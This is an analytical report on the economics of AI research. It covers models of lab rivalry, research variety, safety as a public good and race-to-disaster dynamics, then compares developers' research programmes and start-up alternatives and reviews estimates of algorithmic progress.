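Some research has no market yet. In *Diversity and Technological Progress*, Acemoglu (2010) gives the example of electric cars, which carmakers neglected for decades while improving petrol engines, although many people expected demand to shift eventually. In his simplest model, a scientist divides one unit of time between today's technology and a possible successor. The successor replaces today's technology in the second period with probability p. With probability v, someone else improves on the scientist's result before anyone sells either technology in that period, in which case the scientist earns nothing more from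 it.

If x is the share of time spent on today's technology, and h(x) is the chance of improving it, the scientist's best choice satisfies

h′(x) × [1 + (1 − p)(1 − v)] = h′(1 − x) × p(1 − v)

The left side is the return on a little more time spent on today's technology. The scientist gets it immediately, and again later if the technology survives and nobody has improved on the result. The right side is the return on the successor, which the scientist gets only if the switch happens and nobody has improved on the result by then. As v approaches 1, the right side goes to zero and the scientist spends all their time on today's technology.

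The opposite response would be better for society, which benefits from later improvements whoever makes them. A higher v therefore makes early work on the successor more valuable to society. This mechanism could be strong in AI, where new methods can become outdated within months. In the two-lab example, if there were an even chance that someone else would supersede B before it earned anything, the expected payoff from working on B would drop from 22.5 to 11.25.

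Acemoglu's partial remedy is to have researchers who differ from one another. Those who are better suited to the neglected technology, more optimistic about it, or prefer it for its own sake may work on it even when the average researcher would not. This doesn't restore the ideal amount of variety, but it increases growth in his model.

### Why a laggard may take more risk

If one lab is ahead, customers may stay with it whenever both labs succeed. The laggard then earns 0 if it joins the leader on A. On B it wins whenever B works and A fails, so it expects to earn 0.3 × 0.5 × 100 = 15. It therefore chooses B, which raises the chance that at least one lab succeeds back to 65%. The leader stays on A, where it expects to earn 50 whatever the laggard does.

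A leader might want to follow the laggard instead. *Increasing Dominance With No Efficiency Effect* (Cabral, 2000) models two firms with fixed research budgets that choose between two paths in every period. On the same path they succeed or fail together, and on different paths their results are independent. Their combined profits never change, so one firm gains only what the other loses. A firm far ahead has more to lose if its rival catches up than to gain by extending its lead, so it prefers the same path as the laggard, while the laggard prefers a different one.

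When the two paths are equally promising, the firms are playing matching pennies, and each chooses at random. When one path is slightly better, the leader takes it more often than the laggard does. The laggard accepts a lower chance of success in order to differ from the leader, so on average the leader pulls further ahead.

The two-lab example gives the same pattern in a single round if the leader keeps the full 100 unless the laggard succeeds alone. If the leader always chose A, the laggard would always choose B, and the leader would then do better by switching to B too. In equilibrium, the leader chooses A 70% of the time and the laggard chooses it 30% of the time. The leader's chance of success is 44% and the laggard's is 36%.

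Cabral's result doesn't hold when one path is much better than the other. Both firms then take the better path, because the laggard would otherwise fall even further behind. The model also has only two firms, while frontier AI has at least three leading developers and several close followers. Cabral compares the model to sailing, where the leading boat in a two-boat race can "cover" its rival by copying its moves, but the best tactics are far less clear with more boats.

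Other models support the idea that laggards take more risk, although choosing a riskier path isn't quite the same as choosing a different one. Cabral (2003), in *R&D Competition When Firms Choose Variance*, gives conditions under which the leader chooses a safe technology and the laggard a risky one. Cabral and Anderson, in *Go For Broke or Play it Safe?*, find this behaviour among patient competitors once the gap between them is large enough. *Dynamic Patent Races with Risky Choices* has a similar result for a two-stage race, in which the leader also invests more than the follower.

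The earlier pair of gambles shows why. One had a 10% chance of adding 30 units of effective compute, and the other had a 1% chance of adding 300. A developer 100 units behind could take the lead only with the second gamble. A leader has less use for the larger gain, since the smaller one would already help it stay ahead.

### When rivalry increases variety

Copying can keep a lab on the less promising direction. Suppose a lab that fails can copy a lone winner and take a share s of the prize. If the two labs split up, 35% of the time the lab on A succeeds and the lab on B fails, and 15% of the time the reverse happens. The lab on B therefore copies more often than it is copied, and it expects 22.5 + 20s. Two labs on A succeed or fail together, so copying doesn't change the 25 that each expects. The second lab stays on B once s exceeds 0.125.

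This calculation holds the total amount of research fixed, but easy copying may reduce it. Suppose research costs each lab 10. A lab that did no research and waited to copy its rival's work on A would expect to earn 50 × s. Once s exceeds about 0.42, waiting is more profitable than researching B, and the chance that someone succeeds falls back to 50%. In this example, moderate copying gives the most variety.

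*The road not taken* (Letina 2016) finds that more intense competition after a discovery leads firms to develop a wider variety of projects and duplicate each other less. This can be reconciled with the models in which firms crowd together if rivals with the same product cut prices and shrink the prize they share. In the two-lab example, two winners get 50 each. If a price war reduced that to less than about 43, the second lab would choose B.

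Letina also finds that mergers reduce both duplication and variety. If each research project costs 20 and a tie is worth 40 to each winner, the second lab expects 21 from B, just enough to cover its cost. If the labs merged, B would raise the combined company's expected prize by only 15, from 50 to 65, so the company would drop it. The independent lab is willing to spend more on B because some of the money it expects to win would otherwise go to its rival.

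When budgets are tight, a joint venture can instead lead firms to try more approaches. *Research Joint Ventures* (Brunner, Letina and Schmutzler, 2024) models firms choosing which of many possible approaches to fund when only one is right. If outside finance is expensive enough, two firms that pool their research can stop duplicating projects and spend the savings on others. The budget could also represent researchers' time or a laboratory's capacity, so the model could apply to compute too. But when competition is intense and finance is easy to obtain, a joint venture reduces the chance of a discovery, because firms that share the result can no longer use it to get ahead of each other.

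### How well the models fit AI

Several AI developers sell successful models at once, so the prize is rarely all-or-nothing, and a second success can expand the market as well as divide it. If two winners got 60 each instead of 50, the second lab would expect 30 on A and 24 on B, so it would have a stronger reason to join the leader. The price cuts of July 2026 have the opposite effect. The economic models can therefore predict either more or less variety in AI, depending on how much profit two developers can still make when their products are similar.

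Labs can also often combine directions, such as a better architecture and a better training method. Suppose that when both A and B work, the labs learn each other's method and share a combined prize of 150. The second lab would then expect 26.25 from B and would stay there, as it would for any combined prize above about 133. This argument for variety is strongest where methods fit together easily, and weaker for alternatives that would replace language models altogether.

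The example also gives each lab only one direction, whereas real developers divide their compute among many. If small experiments were enough to show whether A and B worked, each lab would test both and expect 32.5, and competition would not reduce variety. The choice becomes difficult when an idea needs a large share of a lab's compute before it shows any benefit. The theory is therefore most relevant to these large projects and has little relevance to the hundreds of small ones that a large developer can run at once.

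Hopenhayn and Squintani's assumption that the supply of research is fixed is reasonable for AI over a few months, since developers order most of their compute well in advance. The assumption is much weaker over several years, because developers can buy more chips and a bigger prize gives them a reason to.

The models usually assume that firms agree on the odds, which is probably their least realistic assumption here. In the example, a lab would stay on B if it gave B a 35% chance instead of 30%, or A a 45% chance instead of 50%. Nobody can estimate the prospects of an untested research direction that precisely. Even within OpenAI, Jerry Tworek and Jakub Pachocki disagreed about such prospects. Disagreements like this can preserve variety in the way Acemoglu describes, but only if the dissenters can get enough compute.

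These weaknesses also make the theory hard to test. Developers whose methods look alike may have crowded onto one direction because of rivalry, or each may have found independently that it works best. To tell which happened, outsiders would need to know what each developer expected from the directions it rejected.

### Research that helps every rival

Developers have a weaker incentive to do research when its benefits also go to their rivals. Hopenhayn and Squintani cite an estimate that the social return on innovation in general is about twice the private return. The gap could be larger for some safety research, because a serious accident at one developer could harm the public and bring restrictions on the others.

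Suppose a safety project costs 10 and is worth 8 to each of the two labs. It is worth 16 to them together, but neither will pay for it alone. With five labs it would be worth 40 in total, and still none would fund it alone. If it were worth 12 to each, any lab would gain from funding it alone, but each would prefer that another lab did. The project also takes compute and staff away from work that could win the prize, so its true cost may be higher than 10.

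This doesn't apply equally to all safety research. When a technique also makes models easier to sell, as reinforcement learning from human feedback did, its developer can keep much of the benefit. Work that mainly reduces the danger from everyone's models is harder to profit from. Bryan and Lemus' argument about incomplete capture suggests that competition would push developers towards the more saleable safety work, even if their total safety budgets seemed large.

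In the same model, the two labs could remedy this by agreeing to share the project, since each would then pay 5 for a benefit of 8. Bryan and colleagues recommend targeted subsidies and exemptions from competition law for joint research, though they had drug development in mind. Developers may also fund safety for reasons that these models leave out, such as their staff's convictions. Anthropic's staff transfers show that a developer can do this during a race, but not whether it does as much as the industry as a whole would want.

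### A danger that all rivals share

In the models so far, a successful advance is a good outcome. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) study a race in which each advance also increases the risk of a disaster that ends every firm's profits. They recount that at the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said he thought he would support a pause if every competitor paused too. Dario Amodei of Anthropic agreed, but said it was very hard to have an enforceable agreement.

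In the model, two identical firms advance their technology at the same constant speed until each decides to stop permanently. A firm's profit rises with its own technology and falls with its rival's. The hazard, or rate at which disaster strikes, depends only on the more advanced firm's technology. The danger comes from developing the technology, not from using it, so it ends once both firms stop, and they keep their profits.

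At first the hazard is low, and each firm wants to continue regardless of what its rival does. Later, each would rather stop, but only if the other stops too. If the firms can see each other's decisions immediately, they both stop by a certain point. A firm that stops at that point knows that its rival will see it, will have no reason to continue, and will stop as well.

That point can still be very far along. Fudenberg and Koh show that it is where a firm would stop if it always wrongly believed that its rival was about to stop. Such a firm overestimates its gain from continuing, because it expects to pull ahead when the two actually advance together. This point is an upper bound on how far the technology goes, and the point where a monopolist would stop is the lower bound.

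The table applies their formulas to one of their examples. Each firm's prize grows at a rate of 0.3, and the hazard at technology level t is 0.2 × e^(0.4t). In the first row, each firm always gets half the market. In the other rows, a lead increases a firm's share, which adds 0.5 to the rate at which a firm tied with its rival gains from advancing. The upper bound is the technology level at which the hazard reaches the sum of the two rates, 0.8.

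| Case | Level where development stops | Hazard rate there | Chance of disaster on the way |
|---|---|---|---|
| Market shares fixed | 1.0 | 0.30 | 22% |
| Shares depend on the lead, lower bound | 1.9 | 0.43 | 44% |
| Shares depend on the lead, upper bound | 3.5 | 0.80 | 78% |
| Same upper bound, with the hazard halved at every level | 5.2 | 0.80 | 83% |

The parameters are illustrative, so the percentages are not forecasts. But they show how much competition over market share can matter, even when both firms understand the danger and can see everything the other does.

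The last row implies that if safety research halves the hazard at every level of technology, the upper bound moves out until the hazard is as high as before, and the total chance of disaster on the way there rises slightly. In this example, safety research would let the firms reach more advanced technology at a similar risk, but it would not make the race safer unless something else also limited how far they went.

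Delays in seeing a rival's decision make matters worse. A firm that stops falls behind while its rival continues, and the danger lasts until the rival learns that it has stopped. If the delays are long enough, there is an equilibrium in which neither firm ever stops and disaster is certain. If they are short enough, both firms always stop eventually, and the expected overshoot past the upper bound is at most roughly proportional to the average delay.

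Fudenberg and Koh next suppose that each firm may face a reckless rival that will never stop, so the outcome also depends on trust. With very little trust, both firms race until disaster. With intermediate trust, they may either stop at once or race forever, depending on what each expects of the other. With high trust, two rational firms are unlikely to race forever.

Better monitoring can keep both firms from stopping if it is only moderately fast. A firm loses less by stopping first, because a rational rival will follow sooner. But it also loses less by continuing until it has proof that its rival has stopped, and if both firms wait for proof, neither stops. In one example, each firm thinks there is about an 8% chance that its rival is rational. The firms can stop together if news takes more than about 2.3 units of time to arrive on average, but not if the average delay is between about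 0.6 and 2.3. Below about 0.6, it becomes worthwhile for a firm to stop first.

This complicates the case for measures such as Anthropic's plan to let independent evaluators monitor its development from inside. More transparency should eventually help, but a modest improvement could leave rivals waiting for each other. Stopping is also permanent in the model, whereas Anthropic's pre-training delay was temporary and covered only part of its research. A rival that saw the delay could not conclude that Anthropic had left the race, so it had less reason to stop than a firm in the model would.

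## Where developers' research programmes are alike and where they differ

By 2026 the largest developers all followed much the same approach. They pre-train a transformer on enormous amounts of text, improve it with reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a computer can check, and turn it into an agent that can write code for hours with little help. They then use these agents to speed up their own research. They differ mostly in how they carry out these steps. The companies that reject this approach are young and much smaller.

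### The shared recipe

The transformer is a network architecture that Ashish Vaswani and colleagues at Google introduced in *Attention Is All You Need* (2017). Its main component, attention, lets each token draw on information from other tokens in the text. Earlier language models usually processed a text one token at a time. A transformer can process every token of a training text at once, so it makes better use of chips that do many calculations in parallel.

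Reinforcement learning for reasoning became a common part of how developers train frontier models after OpenAI released o1 in September 2024. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist, told the podcast host Dwarkesh Patel in November 2025 that a model may take thousands of steps before it receives a score for its solution, and that it learns nothing until then. Programming suits this method because automatic tests can score the result. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta all sell coding agents.

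OpenAI also uses its agents internally. In a post on the efficiency of GPT-5.6, OpenAI wrote that the model and Codex, the company's coding agent, speed up every stage of its work on making models cheaper to run. Epoch AI found in October 2026 that OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at list prices, had recently been doubling about once a month. That measures how much the agents write, not how much of it is useful.

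### What pulls programmes together

A rival's success makes a research direction much less risky. Sutskever expects that when one company finds a better way to train models, its product will show the others that something different is possible, though not how it works. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) compares this to the four-minute mile, which other runners soon ran after the first had done it. Several developers released reasoning models within months of o1, and some used several times less training compute.

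Scaling up pre-training also appealed to managers. Sutskever calls it a very low-risk investment, because more data and compute reliably gave a better model, whereas researchers told to come up with something new may find nothing. He also thinks pre-trained models resemble one another because they learn from the same data, and that real differences begin only when developers devise their own reinforcement learning. If he is right, developers probably also see similar weaknesses in their models and set their researchers similar problems.

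Researchers take methods and habits with them when they change employers. Customers and benchmarks also narrow a company's choices, because it is harder to explain the value of research to buyers if it doesn't improve test scores. Meta has spent billions on new AI leaders, data centres and star researchers. The Irish Times' *Mark Zuckerberg says Meta has reached AI ‘frontier’* (2026) reports that Meta promoted the resulting model, Muse Wonder, in October by comparing its test scores with those of Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra. Meta sells the best versions of the model to businesses, in direct competition with Anthropic and OpenAI. OpenAI had earlier advertised that GPT-5.6 Sol beat Claude Opus 4.8 at operating a computer while writing 85% fewer tokens.

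Hardware is the least visible influence on research directions. In *The Hardware Lottery* (2020), Sara Hooker argued that ideas often win because they suit the available chips and software, even when other ideas are just as good. For example, Google researchers used 16,000 processor cores in 2012 to train a neural network to recognise cats. A year later, another team did the same task with two ordinary processor cores and four graphics chips. Neural networks had been around for decades, but they became practical only when researchers adopted chips designed for video games. Hooker worries that chips have since become more specialised, which makes ideas that don't fit them more expensive to try.

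The argument explains the popularity of transformers better than it explains the focus on language. Most companies that reject language models still train large neural networks on the same kind of chip. Safe Superintelligence, Sutskever's company, used Google's chips before it turned to Nvidia's, according to Exame's *Nvidia investe na startup mais secreta da IA* (2026). Hardware may therefore have ruled out some ideas that even the companies that reject language models aren't pursuing.

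### A difference that outsiders can measure

OpenAI and Anthropic don't publish the architectures of their main models, but a model's response time gives a clue to its architecture. In standard full attention, each token draws on every earlier one, so doubling the prompt's length roughly quadruples the attention computation. In *Long-context latency scales quadratically for GPT-5.6 but nearly linearly for Claude 5* (September 2026), Epoch AI looked for this pattern in two models from each company.

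Epoch AI measured the delay between sending a prompt and receiving the first piece of the answer. The prompts contained about 50,000 to 900,000 tokens, mostly from old books, and asked for a one-word reply with no reasoning. At that length, reading the prompt should take up most of the delay. Epoch AI sent each model between 30 and 112 requests, one at a time, and shuffled long and short prompts so that a busy period on the servers would not distort how delay appeared to change with length. Every prompt for a given model opened with the same stored text of about 2,000 tokens, then a unique number that stopped the provider from reusing earlier work on the rest. The shared opening made the timings for Claude much steadier, perhaps because it caused all the requests to go to the same machines.

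Epoch AI then fitted the curve

T(x) = α + βx + γx²

where T is the delay in seconds and x is the length of the prompt in millions of tokens. If γ is zero, the delay grows in a straight line. Epoch AI later added GPT-6 Astra. The intervals below come from a slightly different fit, and the last column follows from the fitted curves.

| Model | γ | 95% interval for γ | Share of the delay at 850,000 tokens that comes from the γ term |
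|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 8.0 | 6.8 to 9.1 | 52% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 10.4 | 9.0 to 13.0 | 42% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11.6 | 8.6 to 16.2 | 31% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | −0.2 | −1.2 to 1.3 | about 0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1.6 | −6.3 to 9.7 | 6%, very uncertain |

The evidence is strong for Sonnet and weak for Opus. Opus's timings were so noisy that its interval includes Terra's value of 8.0, which means Opus could curve as much as Terra. Two other ways of handling slow responses gave the same overall result, including the uncertainty about Opus.

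The test can't show which design Anthropic uses. Several Chinese model families, such as Kimi K3 and Qwen3.5, use full attention in one attention layer out of four and linear attention, which takes less compute, in the rest. This cuts the quadratic term to a quarter. Others use sparse attention or limit each token's attention to a fixed window of earlier tokens. Any of these designs might produce a line as straight as Sonnet's. The delay also includes queues and network time, and a provider could flatten the curve without changing the model by using more chips for long prompts. A fast response also doesn't show that a model uses the information in a long prompt well.

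Within the tested range, the difference hardly affects speed. On the fitted curves, a prompt of 850,000 tokens takes about 11.2 seconds on Terra and 11.5 on Sonnet. The difference would matter more for much longer prompts. If the curves continued unchanged to 10 million tokens, far beyond either model's limit, another 10,000 tokens would add 1.66 seconds on Terra and 0.13 on Sonnet.

The companies' prices and default settings fit the timings. OpenAI doubles its input price for prompts above 272,000 tokens, and by default Codex condenses its working history before it gets that long. Anthropic charges the same rate up to a million tokens, and its coding tool allows prompts of that length by default. OpenAI may have decided that most customers don't need such long prompts. But the companies may already be converging again. OpenAI's later GPT-6.1 Sol has a quadratic term 59% smaller than GPT-6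 Sol's, and it is slower on the shortest prompts in the test but faster on the longest.

### What the large developers emphasise

Google DeepMind has the widest programme. Its first paper on Gemini, in 2023, described a model that learned from text, images, audio and video together. In August 2025 it presented Genie 3, which turns a written description into a scene that a user can move through. Genie 3 is a world model, a system that predicts how an environment will change and respond to actions. Critics of language models often champion world models, but they also have support inside DeepMind, one of the largest developers, which called them a stepping stone to general AI. How much compute DeepMind gives to world models is unknown.

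Anthropic concentrates more on coding and automating AI research. It also publishes an unusually large amount of work on interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model. In *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2024), its researchers isolated millions of features in Claude 3 Sonnet, many of which matched recognisable concepts. OpenAI has put more emphasis on general office work. It presented GPT-5.6 as able to turn scattered messages and documents into finished reports.

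Meta has tried hardest to set itself apart, at least in its statements. In *Personal Superintelligence* (July 2025), Mark Zuckerberg promised an assistant that would help each person pursue their own goals, and contrasted this with other companies' plans to automate all valuable work. Meta's Muse assistant, launched in September 2026, orders groceries and books travel, and quickly became the most downloaded app in the United States. But a month later Meta released Muse Wonder as a closed model for businesses. Meta had been the best-known American advocate of open-weight models, so the release made it more like its rivals, both in whom it sells to and in how openly it releases its models.

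Abundant compute has shaped xAI's research. When the company introduced Grok 4 in July 2025, it said it had run reinforcement learning on a cluster of 200,000 chips, using more than ten times as much compute as in its earlier reinforcement learning work. A company with fewer chips could not have chosen that direction. The choice may also have reduced the pressure to economise, since Epoch AI thinks Grok 3 and Grok 4 were probably inefficient for their size.

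Hardware can change the direction of a research programme, as it did at DeepSeek. US export controls left the company with Nvidia's H800, which has slower links to neighbouring chips than the standard version. DeepSeek therefore trained V3 without the common technique of splitting each layer across several chips, which needs fast links. Its best-known result, however, came from reinforcement learning. In its R1 paper of January 2025, DeepSeek reported that a version called R1-Zero had learned to reason at length without first being trained on worked examples.

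These comparisons rely heavily on what companies choose to publish, and a company may publish most about the work that appeals to customers and recruits. The comparisons show differences in emphasis among developers that all train large language models, but not how any developer divides its budget.

### Companies that bet on something else

More radical alternatives have mostly moved to start-ups. Singh's *What are AI neolabs and why are they betting on safe superintelligence?*, citing The Economist, reports that researchers founded 29 such "neolabs" in two years and raised a combined $23 billion. Fewer than 35% of them had released a commercial product. Together they have raised much less than one leading developer now spends in a year. According to Epoch AI, Anthropic was spending on compute and infrastructure at a rate of close to $40 billion a year in the third quarter of 2026.

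The table covers the best-known companies. Its funding figures come from Singh for the first two companies, *AI godfather Yann LeCun’s AMI Labs raises $1 billion funding* (Financial Express) for AMI Labs and World Labs, and *Former Deepmind star lands $1.1bn backing for AI startup* (City AM) for Ineffable Intelligence.

| Company | Led or founded by | Funding | Technical bet | Public results by late 2026 |
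|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe Superintelligence | Ilya Sutskever | about $8 billion | Models that generalise as well as people do | None confirmed |
| Thinking Machines | Mira Murati | $2 billion | Models that customers can adapt | A customisation service and the Inkling models |
| AMI Labs | Yann LeCun | $1.03 billion | World models that predict abstract features | Theory and small experiments by LeCun and academic colleagues |
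| Ineffable Intelligence | David Silver | $1.1 billion | Agents that learn by trial and error, without human data | None known |
| World Labs | Fei-Fei Li | at least $1 billion | Models of physical space | A product for designers and architects |

Safe Superintelligence is the best example of a company abandoning the common recipe because of a belief. Sutskever helped create the GPT models and OpenAI's early reasoning research, so his expertise would have suited any large developer. He left the recipe because he thinks its models generalise far worse than people do. A teenager can learn to drive in about ten hours, without anyone scoring each attempt. Sutskever says he has ideas about why models generalise worse, but won't discuss them. He later said only that the company studies neglected aspects of how the human brain works, according to The Insider's *Nvidia вложила несколько миллиардов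 долларов в ИИ-стартап экс-научного директора OpenAI Ильи Суцкевера*.

Nvidia invested in Safe Superintelligence (SSI) after getting a rare look at its research. In their joint announcement in July 2026, the companies promised a tenfold increase in compute but didn't disclose the size of the investment (NVIDIA, 2026). Reuters and Bloomberg put it at about $5 billion, according to *Nvidia Pours Billions Into Safe Superintelligence*. In late August, an investor said that SSI's first model would appear within days. Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (2026) reported unconfirmed claims that the model could update its own parameters while reading, which ordinary language models don't do. SSI does not appear to have released it since. Nvidia's decision to invest after seeing the research is some evidence that the work is serious, but Nvidia also gains a customer for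 its chips.

Thinking Machines has stayed much closer to the shared recipe. The Tribune's *Thinking Machines unveils Inkling 2 Small model with 594 billion parameters* describes a mixture-of-experts model trained on hundreds of thousands of long coding tasks. The model scored 31 on the Artificial Analysis index, where the leader had scored 58 in October. The company differs from other developers in its customers, who are researchers and businesses that want to adapt a model themselves. It therefore built a service for doing so and planned to release the new model's weights. NVIDIA has agreed to supply the company with systems that will draw at least a gigawatt of power.

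AMI Labs builds on JEPA, an architecture that LeCun introduced at Meta in 2022. JEPA converts its input into abstract features and predicts only those, whereas a language model predicts the next token and many video models predict the next image in full detail. JEPA can therefore leave out unpredictable details, such as the exact movement of every leaf on a tree. In December 2025, LeCun and colleagues published a version with 1.6 billion parameters that performed about as well on image understanding as the best models with 2 billion. It needed 2.85 times fewer decoding operations, according to LeMagIT's *Modèles monde*.

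The theory has advanced further than the practice. Tech Times' *Yann LeCun's World Model Earns a Formal Proof* (2026) describes a May 2026 paper by David Klindt, LeCun and Randall Balestriero on a version called LeJEPA. They proved that LeJEPA recovers the true variables behind its input, such as an object's position and speed, up to a rotation, if those variables follow a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution. They also proved that no other distribution gives the same guarantee among the kinds of world they studied.

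They also tried it on images of a simulated robot arm. When the arm explored its positions evenly, the model recovered the joint angles with an R² of about 0.95, where 1 is perfect. When the arm was pursuing a goal, R² never exceeded 0.5. This seriously limits practical use, because most machines spend their time pursuing goals. A second paper that month found that existing world models were brittle. More recently, LeCun worked with a team at New York University on a world model that corrects itself while planning (NYU Center for Data Science, *Ying Wang introduces world model that keeps learning after training*, 2026). This was a university project, not an AMI Labs product.

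Ineffable Intelligence grew out of the expertise of its founder, David Silver, who led the work on AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the best human Go players. Its successor, AlphaZero, learned entirely from games against itself. Silver now wants agents to discover knowledge by trial and error in simulated environments, and compares human data to a fossil fuel that will run out. The difficulty is that most real-world problems lack Go's fixed rules and clear winner. *AlphaGo’s David Silver puts his superintelligence bet on Google Cloud* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the company has secured Nvidia chips through Google Cloud. According to *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders," hiring veterans from Google DeepMind* (Kahn, 2026), it gave six new hires, several of them from DeepMind, the title of cofounder in September.

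The dissenters also disagree with one another. Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, wrote with Silver in 2025 that future agents would learn mainly from experience. He has since founded Oak Lab with Khurram Javed. According to Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, they argue that the world is far more complex than any simulator, so an agent has to keep learning as it operates. That argument is hard to reconcile with Silver's plan to train agents in simulations. Jerry Tworek's new company, Core Automation, also works on continual learning, which he had wanted OpenAI to support.

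### Do the large developers explore too little?

Sutskever thinks the success of scaling led everyone to do the same thing, and that AI now has more companies than ideas. He also thinks new ideas take little compute to test. AlexNet, the image-recognition network that set off the deep learning boom in 2012, used two graphics chips, and no experiment in the original transformer paper used more than 64. A company doesn't need the largest cluster in the world to find an advance as important as the transformer, although it may need one to build the best product with it.

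Patel objected that the transformer became dominant only after researchers had confirmed its value at larger and larger scales, and Sutskever agreed. A lab with 50 promising ideas needs compute to find out which will work. Sutskever replied that his company, Safe Superintelligence, is closer to its rivals in research compute than in money raised, because they use much of their compute to serve customers and spread the rest over many projects. The point about customers looks weaker now, at least for Anthropic, which used about two thirds of its compute in early 2026 for training, research and internal work, according to the press estimate. Safe Superintelligence itself sought ten times as much compute when it had research it considered worth scaling up.

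LeCun objects to language itself as a source of knowledge. *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (Dina, 2026) reports that he calls large language models a dead end. He has often compared their training data with what a child sees. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and the optic nerves carry roughly 2 megabytes a second, so the child has received about 10^14 bytes of visual data. That is roughly as much as all the text in a large training set, yet the child understands the physical world far better than the models do. The comparison supports learning from video, but it is less clearly an argument against the large developers, since Google already trains Gemini on video. It also leaves out whatever evolution has built into the child's brain.

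Defenders of the current recipe can point to its results, which do not appear to be stalling so far. The best score on Epoch AI's index, which combines many benchmarks, has risen steadily by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning. By mid-2026, GPT-5.6 Sol could complete 62.6% of the tasks in OSWorld 2.0, a test of operating a computer. OpenAI's pre-training also seems to have sped up this year, according to Cotra and Denain's estimate.

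The defenders can also argue that large developers explore new ideas. Google invented the transformer, and OpenAI developed the first reasoning models. Epoch AI observes that many of the most important advances came from the companies with the most compute. It doubts that companies with less compute will innovate faster, although they have more reason to gamble on risky ideas. Many researchers at DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI still expect a lot from language models, according to The Decoder's *Google Deepmind pioneer David Silver departs to found AI startup*.

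Steady gains are good evidence that the current approach still works, but they don't settle whether developers explore enough, because a company could improve every year and still miss something better. Benchmarks also reward the kinds of task that developers train for, so high scores don't answer Sutskever's complaint that models do well on tests and then fail at simple things. Commercial success doesn't refute him either, since he told Patel that he expected companies using the current approach to earn enormous revenue even if it stalled. Better evidence would be a model that learned an unfamiliar job from a few examples, or an alternative that beat language models with the same compute. Neither side had publicly shown such a result by late 2026.

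It may also be better to judge exploration across the industry than one company at a time. Google has invested in both Safe Superintelligence and Ineffable Intelligence, so it can profit from approaches it doesn't lead. If large developers leave unusual ideas to start-ups and investors fund enough of them, the industry could still explore widely. The weak point is the stage after a small success, when an idea needs a great deal of compute but has little evidence to support it. Nvidia was willing to fund that stage at Safe Superintelligence, but few founders have Sutskever's reputation.

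## How fast algorithms improve and how this is measured

The training compute needed to reach a given capability keeps falling. Most estimates of the fall are several-fold a year, but their error bars together run from 1.1 to 300 times a year, according to a February 2026 review by Epoch AI. At 3 times a year, a capability that takes 300 units of compute today will take 100 a year from now. Some of the disagreement comes from thin data, and much of the rest arises because researchers use "algorithmic progress" to describe measurements of different things.

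### Two ways to estimate a rate

The older method fixes a level of capability and tracks the least compute anyone has needed to reach it. Hernandez and Brown, in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020), applied it to AlexNet, the 2012 image-recognition network. They rebuilt popular open-source models and found that matching AlexNet took 44 times less compute than it originally had. The compute needed had halved about every 16 months, a 1.7-fold reduction each year.

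This method needs few assumptions, but its estimate depends heavily on the performance level a researcher picks. Early models could reach an easy level with modestly more compute, so better methods seem to have saved little. Those models might not have reached a hard level even with far more compute, in which case nearly all the progress is attributed to better methods. Epoch AI's *Revisiting algorithmic progress* shows that the choice of benchmark and level can change the estimate by about a factor of ten.

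The other method fits a formula to many models at once. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, did this for 231 language models from 2012 to 2023. They measured capability by loss on two collections of Wikipedia articles and an older research collection, the Penn Treebank. Their formula was roughly

L = A / (N × e^(at))^α + B / (D × e^(bt))^β

where L is the loss, N is the number of parameters, D is the amount of training text and t is the number of years since a starting date. The exponents α and β set how much the loss falls with a larger model or more text. The rates a and b capture progress: a model built a year later behaves as if it were e^a times as large and had trained on e^b times as much text.

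Training compute is proportional to model size times the amount of training text (N × D), so savings in the two multiply. In a hypothetical case, if better methods doubled effective model size every 24 months and effective text every 12, effective compute would double every 8 months, because 1/24 + 1/12 = 1/8. The team's actual estimate was similar, with required compute halving every 8.4 months (95% interval 4.5 to 14.3).

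A halving time of h months corresponds to an improvement of 2^(12/h) times a year. Halving every 8 months gives 2^(12/8), or about 2.8 times a year. The more exact 8.4 months gives 2.7, and the interval becomes 1.8 to 6.3. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a 2024 study for a range of 2 to 6, which matches these figures. If that study is the source of the halving time used here, the report's rate looks current but is based on data that end in 2023, before the first reasoning models.

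Fitting a formula avoids having to choose a level, because the fit in effect averages over all of them. But it takes a lot of data and assumes a form of scaling law that is unlikely to be exactly right, as Anson Ho's *Challenges around definitions of algorithmic progress* (2024) points out. With updated data, the interval for the 2024 study widened to between 1.5 and 64 times a year.

### The newer estimates

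Individual benchmarks become too easy within months or years, which makes long trends hard to follow. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) addressed this in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* by combining 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks into a single capability scale. They estimated that the training compute needed to reach a given level on the scale falls by a factor of about 6 each year, with a range of 1 to 50.

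In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) found that the price of running a finished model to reach a fixed benchmark score fell by a factor of 5 to 10 a year. After they restricted the data to open-weight models, to limit the effect of competition on prices, and divided out the falling cost of hardware, the decline was a factor of about 3 a year. This is close to the 2024 figure for training, but the similarity is less meaningful than it seems because developers can trade training efficiency for running efficiency. They can spend extra compute training a small model for longer so that it is cheaper to run.

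The highest estimate comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which works on the dangers of advanced AI. Its *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) covers models from 2023 to 2025 and estimates that the training compute needed to reach a given capability fell by a factor of 16 to 60 per year, depending on the averaging method.

Epoch AI's review gives 10 times a year as its best guess for the rate of progress when all training compute is counted, including post-training. Anson Ho, who wrote the review and was also a lead author of the 2024 and 2025 studies, gives an 80% interval of 2 to 50 times a year and warns that his guess could change from one day to the next. As of late November 2026, *AI software progress*, Epoch AI's running list of its work on the subject, had no newer estimate of the rate.

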